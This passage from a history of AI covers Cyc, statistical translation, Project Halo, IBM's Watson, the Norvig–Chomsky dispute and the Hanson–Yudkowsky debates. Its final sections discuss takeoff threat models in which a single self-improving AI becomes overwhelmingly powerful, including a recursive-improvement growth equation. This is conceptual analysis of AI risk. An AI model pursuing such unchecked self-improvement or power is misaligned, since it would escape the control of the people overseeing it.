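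Reed acknowledged in 2005 that most SL4 members remained unconvinced by Cyc. Before joining Cycorp in 1999, he had hoped that one motivated person could build a general AI from published research and open-source software. Six years in a company of about 50 people had convinced him that it would take a large team, because each part of the system needed its own specialists. His experience is evidence against a lone inventor building general AI, but not against a single well-funded project doing so, since it could hire the whole team.

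## Statistical methods before deep learning, 1988–2011

While Cycorp's staff were still working out how Cyc might learn for itself, programs that learned from data were replacing hand-written rules in language processing. Each program did one job, such as translating or recognising speech, and their builders did not present them as general intelligences. But they handled ordinary language without anyone writing down what the words meant.

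### Translation as decoding

Early translation programs relied on elaborate hand-written rules for matching grammar and meaning in two languages. In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested using statistics instead, but researchers soon dropped the idea. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) revived it at IBM in *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), the same group wrote that the real obstacles had been weak computers and too little machine-readable text.

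The IBM method treats a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one. Imagine that someone sent an English sentence *e* through a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line, and it came out as the French sentence *f*. To translate *f*, the program has to guess *e*. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each guess:

P(*e* | *f*) = P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*) / P(*f*)

P(*f*) is the same for every guess, so the program looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The language model supplies P(*e*), the probability that an English speaker would produce *e*, and the translation model supplies P(*f* | *e*), the probability that *e* would be translated as *f*. The translation model does not have to handle word order accurately, because the language model gives jumbled English a low probability.

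IBM trained the program on debates from the Canadian parliament, which keeps its records in English and French. English-speaking members show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!", while French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The program learned that *hear* produces no French word with probability 0.584 and one French word with probability 0.416, and that this word is *bravo* with probability 0.992. "Hear, hear!" can become "Bravo!" in two ways, because either *hear* can produce the word while the other produces nothing. The total probability is 2 × 0.416 × 0.992 × 0.584, or about 0.48.

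The table compares three possible translations of the French "Bravo!" The values of P(*e*) and the 0.90 in the last row are made up.

| English sentence *e* | P(*e*) | P(*f* given *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear, hear! | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.00048 |
| Hear! | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.000004 |
| Bravo! | 0.00002 | 0.90 | 0.000018 |

The literal translation has the highest P(*f* | *e*), but "Hear, hear!" wins because English-speaking members say it much more often.

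The program learned word translations without being given a dictionary or told which words matched. It began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word, then improved these guesses step by step. Suppose the only data are "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". A simplified version of the method first divides the credit for each French word equally between the English words in its pair. *The* gets credit for *la* twice, but for *maison* and *fleur* only once each, so the probability that *the* produces *la* rises from 1/3 to 1/2. On the next pass, *house* gets more of the credit for *maison*, and the probability rises to 0.6. Further passes bring it close to 1.

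IBM's program estimated 81 million numerical parameters from 40,000 pairs of English and French sentences. In these estimates, the English word *not* usually produces two French words, most often *ne* and *pas*, as in French negation.

The language model was even simpler because it only counted short sequences of words. The team tested one version by separating 38 short English sentences into words and having the model put the words back in order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and put eight more in a different order that kept the meaning.

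Brown and colleagues then had the full system translate 73 new French sentences, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words. They judged 48 percent of the translations reasonable, and 37 percent were ungrammatical. Correcting the output still took about 60 percent fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. The program treated *va* and *vont*, two forms of the French verb for "go", as unrelated words, and it had no concept of going. But the team had trained the translation model on only about one percent of their data, so they could easily try to improve it by training on more.

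### More text or a better method?

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), the Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill tested how much existing methods improved when trained on more text. They wanted a better grammar checker and tried this before designing a cleverer method. The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as *then* and *than*. Nobody had to label training examples by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right word. The researchers hid that word and had the program fill the gap.

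Earlier work on this task had used a million words at most. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from sources such as news articles, scientific abstracts and literature, and tested four learning methods on a separate million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Every method was still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same amount of accuracy. They gave exact figures for two pairs of words:

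| Words | Accuracy after 1 million words | Accuracy after 1 billion words | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *then*, *than* | 96.2% | 98.8% | 68% |
| *among*, *between* | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |

A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), reported that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The simplest method chose whichever word had appeared most often between the words on either side of the gap. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Researchers who compared methods only on small collections could therefore have chosen the wrong ones.

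More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words, and attributed 57 percent to informative words missing from the training text, which a larger collection might supply. Another 42 percent needed information that the method didn't use, such as the meaning of the whole sentence. The extra text also had to be labelled with correct answers. When the programs labelled new text themselves and learned from those labels, accuracy rose a little and then fell.

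### A chemistry examination for hand-built knowledge

Project Halo was a demanding test of hand-built knowledge bases. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started it as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. In 2002 Vulcan hired teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of introductory college chemistry.

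Vulcan then isolated the three systems on its own computers and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) examination, which American high-school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations gave the systems no extra help. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

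Most of the professors gave all three systems over 40 percent for correctness. The organisers considered this comparable to an AP grade of 3 out of 5, close to the human average of 2.82. SRI came first overall, slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Cycorp came third. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70 percent and Cycorp slightly over 50 percent. The results were impressive because the systems had to work out answers that appeared in no text. But the examination covered only a small part of the AP syllabus, and people had already interpreted the English questions for the systems.

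Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the other two, because the team had included thousands of existing Cyc concepts, whereas Ontoprise had started from nothing. Under Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis, the extra knowledge should have helped with unexpected questions, but the organisers found no measurable advantage, even in a section that required some common sense. The test covered only seventy pages of chemistry, which left little room for distant analogies, and Cycorp also lost marks because its system sometimes gave several answers to a multiple-choice question. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a large store of general knowledge automatically makes a system better at a new subject.

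All three systems failed to explain how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of the formula. They had the relevant facts about chemical formulas but no method for working out the difference. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have counted such a method as more knowledge, but someone would still have had to write it.

The organisers estimated that each team had spent about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. They wrote that the cost would have to fall significantly before anyone could build a Digital Aristotle this way.

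### The case for data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued for learning from the web. They praised Project Halo but pointed out that nobody could pay its cost of $10,000 per page for the web's trillion pages. The total would be ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. This is a strong argument against encoding everything by hand, but Lenat had only wanted people to type in enough common sense for Cyc to learn the rest by reading.

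Halevy and his coauthors at Google argued that statistical methods had done best at translation and speech recognition because people do these jobs every day and leave behind huge numbers of worked examples. By 2009 statistical translation programs consisted mostly of large tables of memorised phrases. Their builders added general rules, such as those for dates and numbers, only where these worked better than memorising. In the researchers' experience, "simple models and a lot of data" invariably beat more elaborate models with less data.

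"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) argued that memorising examples can work even though the number of possible sentences is infinite, because people care about only a finite number of distinctions. A billion or so examples may therefore cover most of what a task needs. The paper cited a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions. Lenat had also predicted that Cyc would improve sharply beyond a certain size, but people had to enter its knowledge by hand, which made it much harder to test a collection a thousand times larger.

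Halevy and colleagues argued that researchers did not have to choose between hand-coded logic and counting words. A designer needs a formal language, a way to fill it with knowledge and a way to draw inferences, and these can be combined in many ways. They described a program that extracted "kale is high in calcium" and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" from a collection of 100 million web pages and combined them to answer a question about vegetables. Cyc was built to make this sort of inference, but the program got its assertions from text.

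### Watson

IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* on 14 January 2011, its project leader Ferrucci (2013) recalled. The match aired a month later. Players lose money for wrong answers, so they need to judge how likely they are to be right before pressing the buzzer. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) found in *Building Watson* that winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. IBM's previous question-answering program got 13 percent right when it had to answer every clue.

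Watson dealt with a clue in four stages:

1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of answer was needed, partly with hand-written grammar rules.
2. It searched stored encyclopedias, news articles, databases and other sources for several hundred possible answers, and a quick check reduced these to about 100.
3. It looked for more evidence about each remaining answer, and over 50 scoring programs rated that evidence in different ways.
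4. It combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. It had learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers.

One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Scorers that counted shared words or looked for similar word sequences rated Ford and Nixon about equally. Another scorer compared the grammatical roles in the clue and the sentence, and it favoured Nixon because he received the pardon. No scorer had to be reliable by itself. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because its border dispute with Chile was often in the news. Watson chose Argentina because geographical evidence, matching passages and reliable sources outweighed those scores.

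People built much of Watson by hand, including its grammar rules and many of its scorers, some of which reasoned about dates and places. Watson also used WordNet, a hand-made database of how words are related, and the ontology Yago. But the team did not try to write down the answers or encode facts specially for the quiz. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different kinds of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

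A televised match is a small sample, as Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand. By 2010, however, Watson was attempting 70 percent of unseen test clues and answering about 85 percent of those correctly. This had taken about 20 researchers three years and more than 5,500 experiments. They found that no single algorithm dominated, and most of the progress was gradual.

### Norvig and Chomsky

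A few months after Watson's win, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised statistical language research at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. He acknowledged some successes but objected to defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data", a notion he thought was new in the history of science. Norvig (2011), in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, replied that accurate description had always been central to science, and that engineering success was evidence, though not proof, that a model had got something right.

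According to Norvig, all the major search engines and speech recognition systems used trained probabilistic models, and all the top entrants in translation competitions used statistical methods. He had himself switched to probabilities after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work. He called Watson "thoroughly probabilistic and trained", which fairly describes how it weighed evidence but omits how much of the system people had designed.

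The dispute was partly about what statistical models could do. In 1957 Chomsky had pointed out that English speakers had never come across either "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse, yet only the first is grammatical. He thought this showed that probability was no guide to grammar. But a model can estimate the probability of a new sentence from the words and combinations it has seen. Fernando Pereira had trained a model on newspaper text that made the first sentence 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books published before 1955, which could not contain Chomsky's sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

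Chomsky was right that a model that looks back only a fixed number of words can't handle all of English. A speaker can put any number of *ever*s between "I never" and "fiddle", and the verb still has to agree with "I". Norvig accepted this but replied that the objection applied to one kind of statistical model and that others could represent sentence structure.

Their deeper disagreement was about explanation. Chomsky wanted a small set of principles that explain why languages are as they are, and compared gathering observations without such principles to collecting butterflies. Norvig thought language was too messy for this. Even the spelling rule "i before e" was less accurate with "except after c" added, falling from 79 to 75 percent on a trillion words of text because of words such as *science* and *ancient*.

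Yet one of Norvig's own examples shows why explanation matters. If every judge on the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other, a formula and a table can both give the number of handshakes for up to nine judges. If Congress adds a tenth, the formula still works but the table has no entry. A model that only matches past data may fail in the same way when conditions change. Norvig's argument holds up well for ordinary language, but it does not establish that prediction from examples will be enough for a machine that must handle situations unlike any in its data.

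### Why both sides could claim the results

Banko and Brill's programs improved with more training text, whereas the Halo teams had to pay specialists to encode each additional page. Those who favoured learning took this as a reason for systems to acquire knowledge from text rather than have experts enter it by hand.

However, the same results also supported Lenat's view that intelligence depends on a large amount of specific knowledge. The translation programs worked because they had memorised millions of phrases, and Watson needed over a hundred techniques and a large library. Norvig wrote that an adult speaker must know billions of facts about language, such as that people call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game". On this point he was closer to Lenat than to Chomsky, although he expected a machine to learn such facts from text. In 2011, Hanson cited both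 Watson and Norvig's essay to support his view that content matters more than architecture.

None of these systems came close to the breadth either side hoped for. IBM tested how well Watson's design transferred by giving it questions from a standard research competition, which were simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 it initially answered about 35 percent correctly. Accuracy rose above 60 percent after researchers spent a few weeks adding components from two older programs and retraining the weights. The engineers had worked quickly, but the system had not adapted itself even to another set of factual questions. Much of the design work people still had to do for each task went into the intermediate steps between the raw text and the answer, and neural networks began to learn more of those steps after 2012.

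## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether Cyc held knowledge, 2008–2011

Ten years after their exchange on the Extropians list, Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing for the same blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson was now an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky worked at an institute he had founded to promote safe AI. In late 2008 they debated takeoff on the blog. Cyc came up because Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko, which Lenat built "before he started wasting his life on Cyc", might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory of why Cyc was the right next step, and asked what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky replied by listing titles of his earlier posts. On 1 December Hanson answered with a post called "I Heart Cyc".

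### Hanson's defence

Hanson took three main points from the posts on the list. The first was that AI researchers had wasted time on messy logics full of exceptions when methods based on probability worked much better. The second was that deriving particular facts from general principles is more useful than being told many facts. The third was that the words people use depend on a great deal of hidden mental machinery. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of this. But Lenat had reason to dispute the first point, because Cyc relied on default rules with exceptions, and his team had deliberately removed most of its numerical certainties.

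As in 1998, Hanson accepted the lesson Lenat drew from Eurisko, which he now summarized as the claim that architecture is overrated. He thought anyone who admired Eurisko as much as Yudkowsky did should take that lesson seriously. He listed the usual complaints about Cyc: that its representations were too much like logic and language, that its builders had started from odd examples such as encyclopedia articles, that it answered questions instead of acting, that the team rebuilt it too often or not often enough, and that Cycorp kept most of it private. He wrote that any project of that size would attract such disputes, and that none of the choices was obviously a serious mistake.

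Hanson also quoted Guha and Lenat's 1993 reply to their critics, in which they described Cyc as an engineering effort to build a "shared information resource" for many programs, not just a test of a hypothesis. On this description, Cyc could be useful without ever becoming intelligent. Hanson therefore predicted that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's assertions and translate them into their own formats, since no other source had the same size, scope and integration. One commenter objected that no major project had ever done so. Another suggested that nobody had got far enough to need it.

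Hanson did not think Cyc was close to human-level intelligence. It seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense, and he found it hard to see how a system that only drew conclusions and asked questions could be very dangerous.

### Taking the names away

Yudkowsky first responded, "You heart what?" He thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge, and proposed testing this by replacing every English name in the program with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do.

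The idea came from Drew McDermott, who had similarly attacked AI programs in 1976, long before he gave up on expressing common sense in logic. In *Truly Part of You*, one of the posts on his list, Yudkowsky describes McDermott's example of a program that represents happiness by linking the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advised programmers to change such names to something like G1073 and see whether they still admired the program. He gave similar advice, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), for a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The programmer should rename it G0034 and then try to convince someone that it understands anything.

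The three assertions about a glass of water from the start of this history look like this after the change:

1. Every G1 is a G2.
2. G3 is a G4.
3. If *x* is a G2, *y* is a G4, *x* G5 *y*, and *x* is G6, then *y* G7 *x*.

A reader who had never seen the originals could not tell that these statements were about a glass. They could equally mean that every theatre is a public building, that *Hamlet* is a play, and that if a public building is showing a play and is on fire, the play stops at that building. The inference engine would take the same steps in either case.

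By contrast, Yudkowsky wrote, the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well after the change. He allowed that Cyc might really understand the word "four", because it could perhaps count. He also allowed that it could check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he called nearly everything else in it "fake knowledge". He added that Cyc lacked probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, senses and the ability to act, and that he would not fear it even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon.

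Three assertions are too few to identify a subject, but Cyc had over a million. One commenter on Hanson's post compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where a short message can have many possible readings but a long one usually has only one that makes sense. If the assertions also described the shape of a G1, what people make it from, and what happens when someone drops it, the theatre would soon stop fitting. A large enough knowledge base might therefore fit only the real world, even without its English names. Finding that fit would take enormous computation and someone or something that already knew the world, and Cyc had no way to do it. So the assertions could contain information about glasses even though Cyc could not connect that information to any actual glass.

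### What the test measures

Hanson replied that conversation is also a kind of action. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random symbol, you could no longer talk to anyone, although you would know as much as before. He therefore thought that replacing words with random symbols was a terrible test of the knowledge people use in conversation.

The answer depends on which names change. If someone renames only the symbols inside Cyc and updates its dictionary so that typing "relaxing" still reaches the right concept, Cyc works exactly as before, and its picture search still finds the men in beachwear. Deep Blue needs a similar link, because an operator could not move its pieces if its output used random names for the squares. If the words that people type and read also change, Cyc becomes useless for conversation, as a person would.

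A person can recover, though, much as a traveller in a country with an unfamiliar language starts to learn the new words by watching people point at things, pass the bread or open a door. (This works only if each word keeps the same new symbol every time it is used.) Cyc in 2008 had no senses and could not reliably learn from text, so a person would have had to restore the connections by hand. Hanson was right that losing one's words does not show a lack of knowledge, but his reply does not address Cyc's inability to relearn them.

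Relearning also mattered most to Yudkowsky. In *Truly Part of You* he wrote that if you delete the English names, "they don't grow back", and suggested asking of any belief whether you could work it out again if you forgot it. If a program has only stored the fact that seven plus six is thirteen, and that fact is deleted, a person has to type it in again.

*Artificial Addition*, another post on the list, describes a world where people add by instinct without knowing how. Experts there build calculators by entering sums into a giant table. A table covering every pair of numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't understand addition will keep enlarging the table and wonder why their machine is still so limited.

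Cyc was better than a table because its builders preferred general rules, and its engine could derive particular facts from them. If someone deleted the statement that a collie is an animal, Cyc could recover it from the links between collies, dogs and mammals. It could not recover those links, or the rule that people have to be awake to eat. The parable also depends on common sense having something like a rule for carrying, which Hanson doubted.

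A language model gives mixed results on Yudkowsky's test. It receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, and its training method makes no use of the English spelling. Shuffling the numbers before training would therefore not affect how well the model learned, but shuffling them afterwards would make it produce nonsense, much as Hanson said a person would. With enough further training on shuffled text, the model could learn the new numbering from the way the symbols occur together, which Cyc could not do, and could again continue a story about an upturned glass. Brian Cantwell Smith's objection to Cyc could still be raised against the claim that the model knows what a glass is, at least if it trained only on text. A model that also trains on pictures has some connection between its symbols and the look of a glass.

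### The chimpanzee and the capital of France

Yudkowsky also used chimpanzees to illustrate what he thought Cyc lacked. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have brains with much the same structure, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A trainer could teach one to hold up three signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but the chimpanzee would not understand what they meant. He considered a chimpanzee's mind vastly more sophisticated than Cyc, so he saw no reason to credit Cyc with understanding just for producing the same sentence.

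Hanson answered that computers can do many things nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, and that AI research should not limit itself to what chimpanzees can do. He argued that researchers should develop whatever weak abilities are most likely to lead to stronger ones. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best place to start.

The chimpanzee example shows that producing a correct sentence is poor evidence of understanding, but Cyc could also draw inferences. With suitable rules about capitals and governments, it could infer that someone visiting the French parliament should travel to Paris, which a chimpanzee that had memorised three signs could not do. Cyc could not, however, have recognised Paris on arrival. Hanson and Yudkowsky both asked whether Cyc had knowledge, when it clearly had some of the abilities that usually come with knowledge and lacked others.

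In the comments, another reader argued that symbols are knowledge only for a system that can use them, just as a banknote is money only where people accept it. He considered obtaining information the easy part and gave the board game Go as an example. A book of problems can help a motivated person become a strong player, and there were hundreds of such books, but he said nobody had written a program that played at that level. Hanson replied that this was another reason to value Cyc, because its assertions were more structured than ordinary writing. He expected AIs that could use Cyc to be possible well before AIs that could use ordinary writing.

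Language models learned from ordinary writing without using Cyc first. Structure makes a single statement easier for a program to parse, but a statistical learner needs to see each word in many contexts. Cyc had about ten assertions per term in 2002, by Reed's count. The web has millions of sentences containing the word "glass". Few of them state the obvious facts about glasses, but many describe people filling, dropping and breaking them.

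### Neither logic nor neural networks

Yudkowsky held Cyc in contempt, but he did not side with neural networks either. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a post of 17 November 2008, he complained that people who heard he worked in AI kept asking whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if those were the only options. Supporters of neural networks argued that decades of failure by logical AI showed the need for their own approach. Yudkowsky replied that one method's failure is very little evidence about which other method will succeed. Neural networks had also failed to produce general intelligence for thirty years, and he didn't think that alone proved anything either.

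Yudkowsky considered neural networks a more serious method than logical programs. A network trained by backpropagation used deeper mathematics than a program that concluded that Socrates was mortal, and more of its real work happened on the computer, where a researcher could study it. The logical program relied on the thinking of the person who typed in its assertions. Yudkowsky was also impressed by a robot that learned to run in about a minute with a network of roughly twenty neurons. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew exactly how the network worked.

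Yudkowsky disliked the idea that not understanding a method could be a point in its favour. Someone had told him that Google's Arabic translator was a triumph for this idea because nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He thought this was no more remarkable than a chess program whose programmers played badly, because the team understood the algorithm. When he asked Norvig, who was at the same conference, Norvig said the team had started with a proper Bayesian calculation and then moved a few steps away from it.

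On 7 December Yudkowsky published "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which put Cyc's approach and neural networks on one list of bad plans. In paraphrase, the plans were:

1. Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts and let the computer reason about them.
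4. Scan a brain in detail and copy all its parts.
5. Use an enormous amount of computing power to repeat evolution.

He wrote that all five are ways to convince yourself that you can build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He expected the fourth and fifth to succeed eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say the same of the first or third. He compared their supporters to alchemists, who memorised what acids did to various substances and never saw themselves as lacking chemistry. He added that neural network researchers had criticised logical AI for years, but could not ask its supporters to explain step by step how their deductions would produce intelligence, because the researchers had no such explanation for their own networks.

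Hanson replied that some systems are a mass of details, and the only way to master them is to learn those details. He argued that anyone relying on future insights should ask how many they needed and how often such insights had come in the past, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them soon.

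The first plan on the list comes closest to how companies later built language models, although they also needed huge amounts of text and better algorithms than those of 2008. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, had already objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning regularly produced such programs that beat the alternatives. Later readers have disagreed about whether Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail or only said that their resemblance to the brain was a bad reason to expect success. The second claim is still sound, but he clearly didn't expect much from neural networks, and his list was wrong about its first entry as practical advice on where to look for general intelligence.

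Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the method works. He told one enthusiast that if you don't know how an AI works, you have no grounds for predicting that it will do anything good. This objection matters more now than it did in 2008 because neural networks are more powerful.

### Content and architecture

On 6 December, in a post called "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's claim that AIs with different designs could not easily trade what they knew. Yudkowsky had argued that two such AIs would store the concept of an apple so differently that one could learn it from examples more easily than import it from the other. Hanson said this difficulty reflected the habits of visionaries who all started from scratch, and that commercial programmers worked much harder to share standards. He wrote that the whole point of Cyc was to stop AI researchers from neglecting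 this work. He called it "pure fantasy" that someone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Nobody could build a cell or a developed economy that way, he argued, because such systems need good content as well as good structure.

Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson agreed that it does, but said that it also inherits a lot of genetic information about which patterns to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. By content he meant anything within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. Yudkowsky pictured a similar AI but thought it could start with much less built-in information and work out the rest as it developed. Hanson replied that such an AI would not get very far without some way to inherit "big chunks of the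 vast human content heritage".

In *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, a later discussion of Hanson's first post, a reader made the same comparison with humans to argue against Lenat. The reader argued that humans learn nearly everything during their lives, starting from a set of instructions smaller than some existing software. The reader suggested that if the architectures of the time were already good enough, AIs probably learned slowly because their computers were too weak.

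Language models make Hanson's claim hard to judge. They learn by predicting raw text, which sounds like the method he called a fantasy, but that text is a large part of the human heritage he said an AI would have to inherit. He was right only if "raw data" means things like camera images and sensor readings and excludes text that nobody has organised for a machine.

On 7 December Hanson defined content as a system's "small modular features" and architecture as its "most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if someone can add, remove or change it without redesigning the rest. In Cyc, the assertion that a grebe has small wings for its body is content, while the choice between frames and predicate calculus is architecture, because changing it meant rewriting the whole knowledge base. Program code can also be content, such as a special-purpose reasoning program in Cyc's heuristic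 level that the team could add without touching the others.

The definition works well for Cyc, where most of the details are also separate pieces, but less well for a neural network. A network's layout and training method are architecture, because they involve relatively few choices and affect everything. The learned weights hold most of the detail, which Hanson associated with content, but they aren't modular, so nobody can take one fact out and put it into another network. Developers can instead share the training text or copy the whole network. This matters for Hanson's case against foom, which relied on AI projects sharing small pieces of content.

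### Cyc as evidence, 2011

At the end of June 2011, the two men debated takeoff in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Hanson again cited Eurisko, and agreed with Lenat that it had stopped improving because it had so little knowledge.

Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was still trying to fix that fifteen years later (it was actually 27) and that Cyc did not seem to work even as well as Eurisko. Lenat had expected Cyc to take off once it had enough knowledge, and it hadn't, which Yudkowsky called "an iota of evidence" against the content view. Hanson said Cyc was an impressive system and nobody had known how much knowledge was necessary, so apparently it did not have enough yet. Yudkowsky said this did not quite make the theory unfalsifiable, and that each year without success falsified it a little more.

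Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against the theory if the theory made success by 2011 more likely. As a made-up example, suppose someone gives the content view a 50 percent chance of being true and is certain that Cyc would fail if it were false. If Cyc had a 20 percent chance of learning quickly by 2011 under the content view, its failure lowers the probability of the view to about 44 percent. If Cyc had a 90 percent chance, the probability falls to about 9 percent. Lenat had expected reading and machine learning to start taking over in the mid-1990s, so Cyc's record is strong evidence against his version of the theory. Hanson named neither a date nor a size for the knowledge base, so his version predicted very little about Cyc, and the record is only weak evidence against it.

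Later in the debate, Yudkowsky made an argument that did not depend on Cyc. Even if intelligence needs a great deal of content, he said, Hanson's conclusion follows only if there is "no master trick" for learning or producing that content. His examples of such tricks were updating beliefs on evidence, which a computer would have to approximate, and the experimental method, which worked in both chemistry and biology. He added that an AI would not have to go through college because it could download what people already knew from the internet. Hanson replied that, according to research on innovation, most progress comes from many small gains. But that research describes how people and firms make discoveries, and a machine that reads what they have already written down does not have to repeat the process.

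In a written summary on 3 July, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have sought "the wrong content or format". The second explanation weakens part of the case for Cyc, because the format of a knowledge base affects every assertion in it and so counts as architecture by Hanson's own definition. Guha and Lenat had also treated representation as separate from content. If Cyc failed to learn because its million assertions were in the wrong form, architecture had mattered more than either Lenat or Hanson thought.

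## Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast and how local a takeoff would be, 2008–2013

The blog debate of late 2008 was mainly about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and Cyc was a side issue. By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. But Hanson put the chance of a sudden leap by one hand-coded AI at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson expected the first machine minds to arrive in about two to six decades and to be emulations, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers.

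### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps most of the improvements to itself and uses them to make still better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

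The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the possibilities long before most people, and he had a skilled team and several years to work. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team with an AI should do any better.

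Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software helped the engineers somewhat, but they were not "running on [their] own chips", so the improvements never reached the minds that did the work. He compared Engelbart to someone who buys a low-interest bond and finds that the interest doesn't pay for many more bonds.

### Feedback

Yudkowsky set out his own argument on 1 December. Natural selection built the human brain, which did not change how natural selection worked. People then used their brains to develop science and technology, though those brains had changed little since before farming. In both cases, the process doing the improving was roughly constant. Yudkowsky thought that natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, and that brains had improved technology exponentially or a little faster.

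A self-improving AI, by contrast, could use some of its work to improve itself. Writing a chess program would not make it better at programming, but if it designed a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could install that design in itself and be more capable when it started the next task.

To show what this does to a growth curve, let *y* be the total progress made by time *t*. When the improver is constant, progress follows some curve *y* = *f*(*t*). When progress feeds back into the improver, *y* takes the place of time in the function, which now gives the rate of progress:

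d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

Yudkowsky explained this with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to what they already have, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Their holdings grow with compound interest, as e^(*mt*).

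Yudkowsky used such equations to argue that nobody should extend past growth curves into a future with a new feedback loop. He did not think the equations could describe a real AI. He expected that a self-improving AI would either soon stall or improve faster and faster until it was far beyond human ability. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, stalls after one round: it can process its own code and gain perhaps 50 percent in speed, but it can't do this again. Eurisko completed a few rounds before it stalled. To progress at a pace that people could follow, an AI would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a possibility Yudkowsky called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

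### How narrow is the keyhole?

A simple family of equations is enough to test this claim. Suppose d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*r*, where *y* starts at 1 and *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress.

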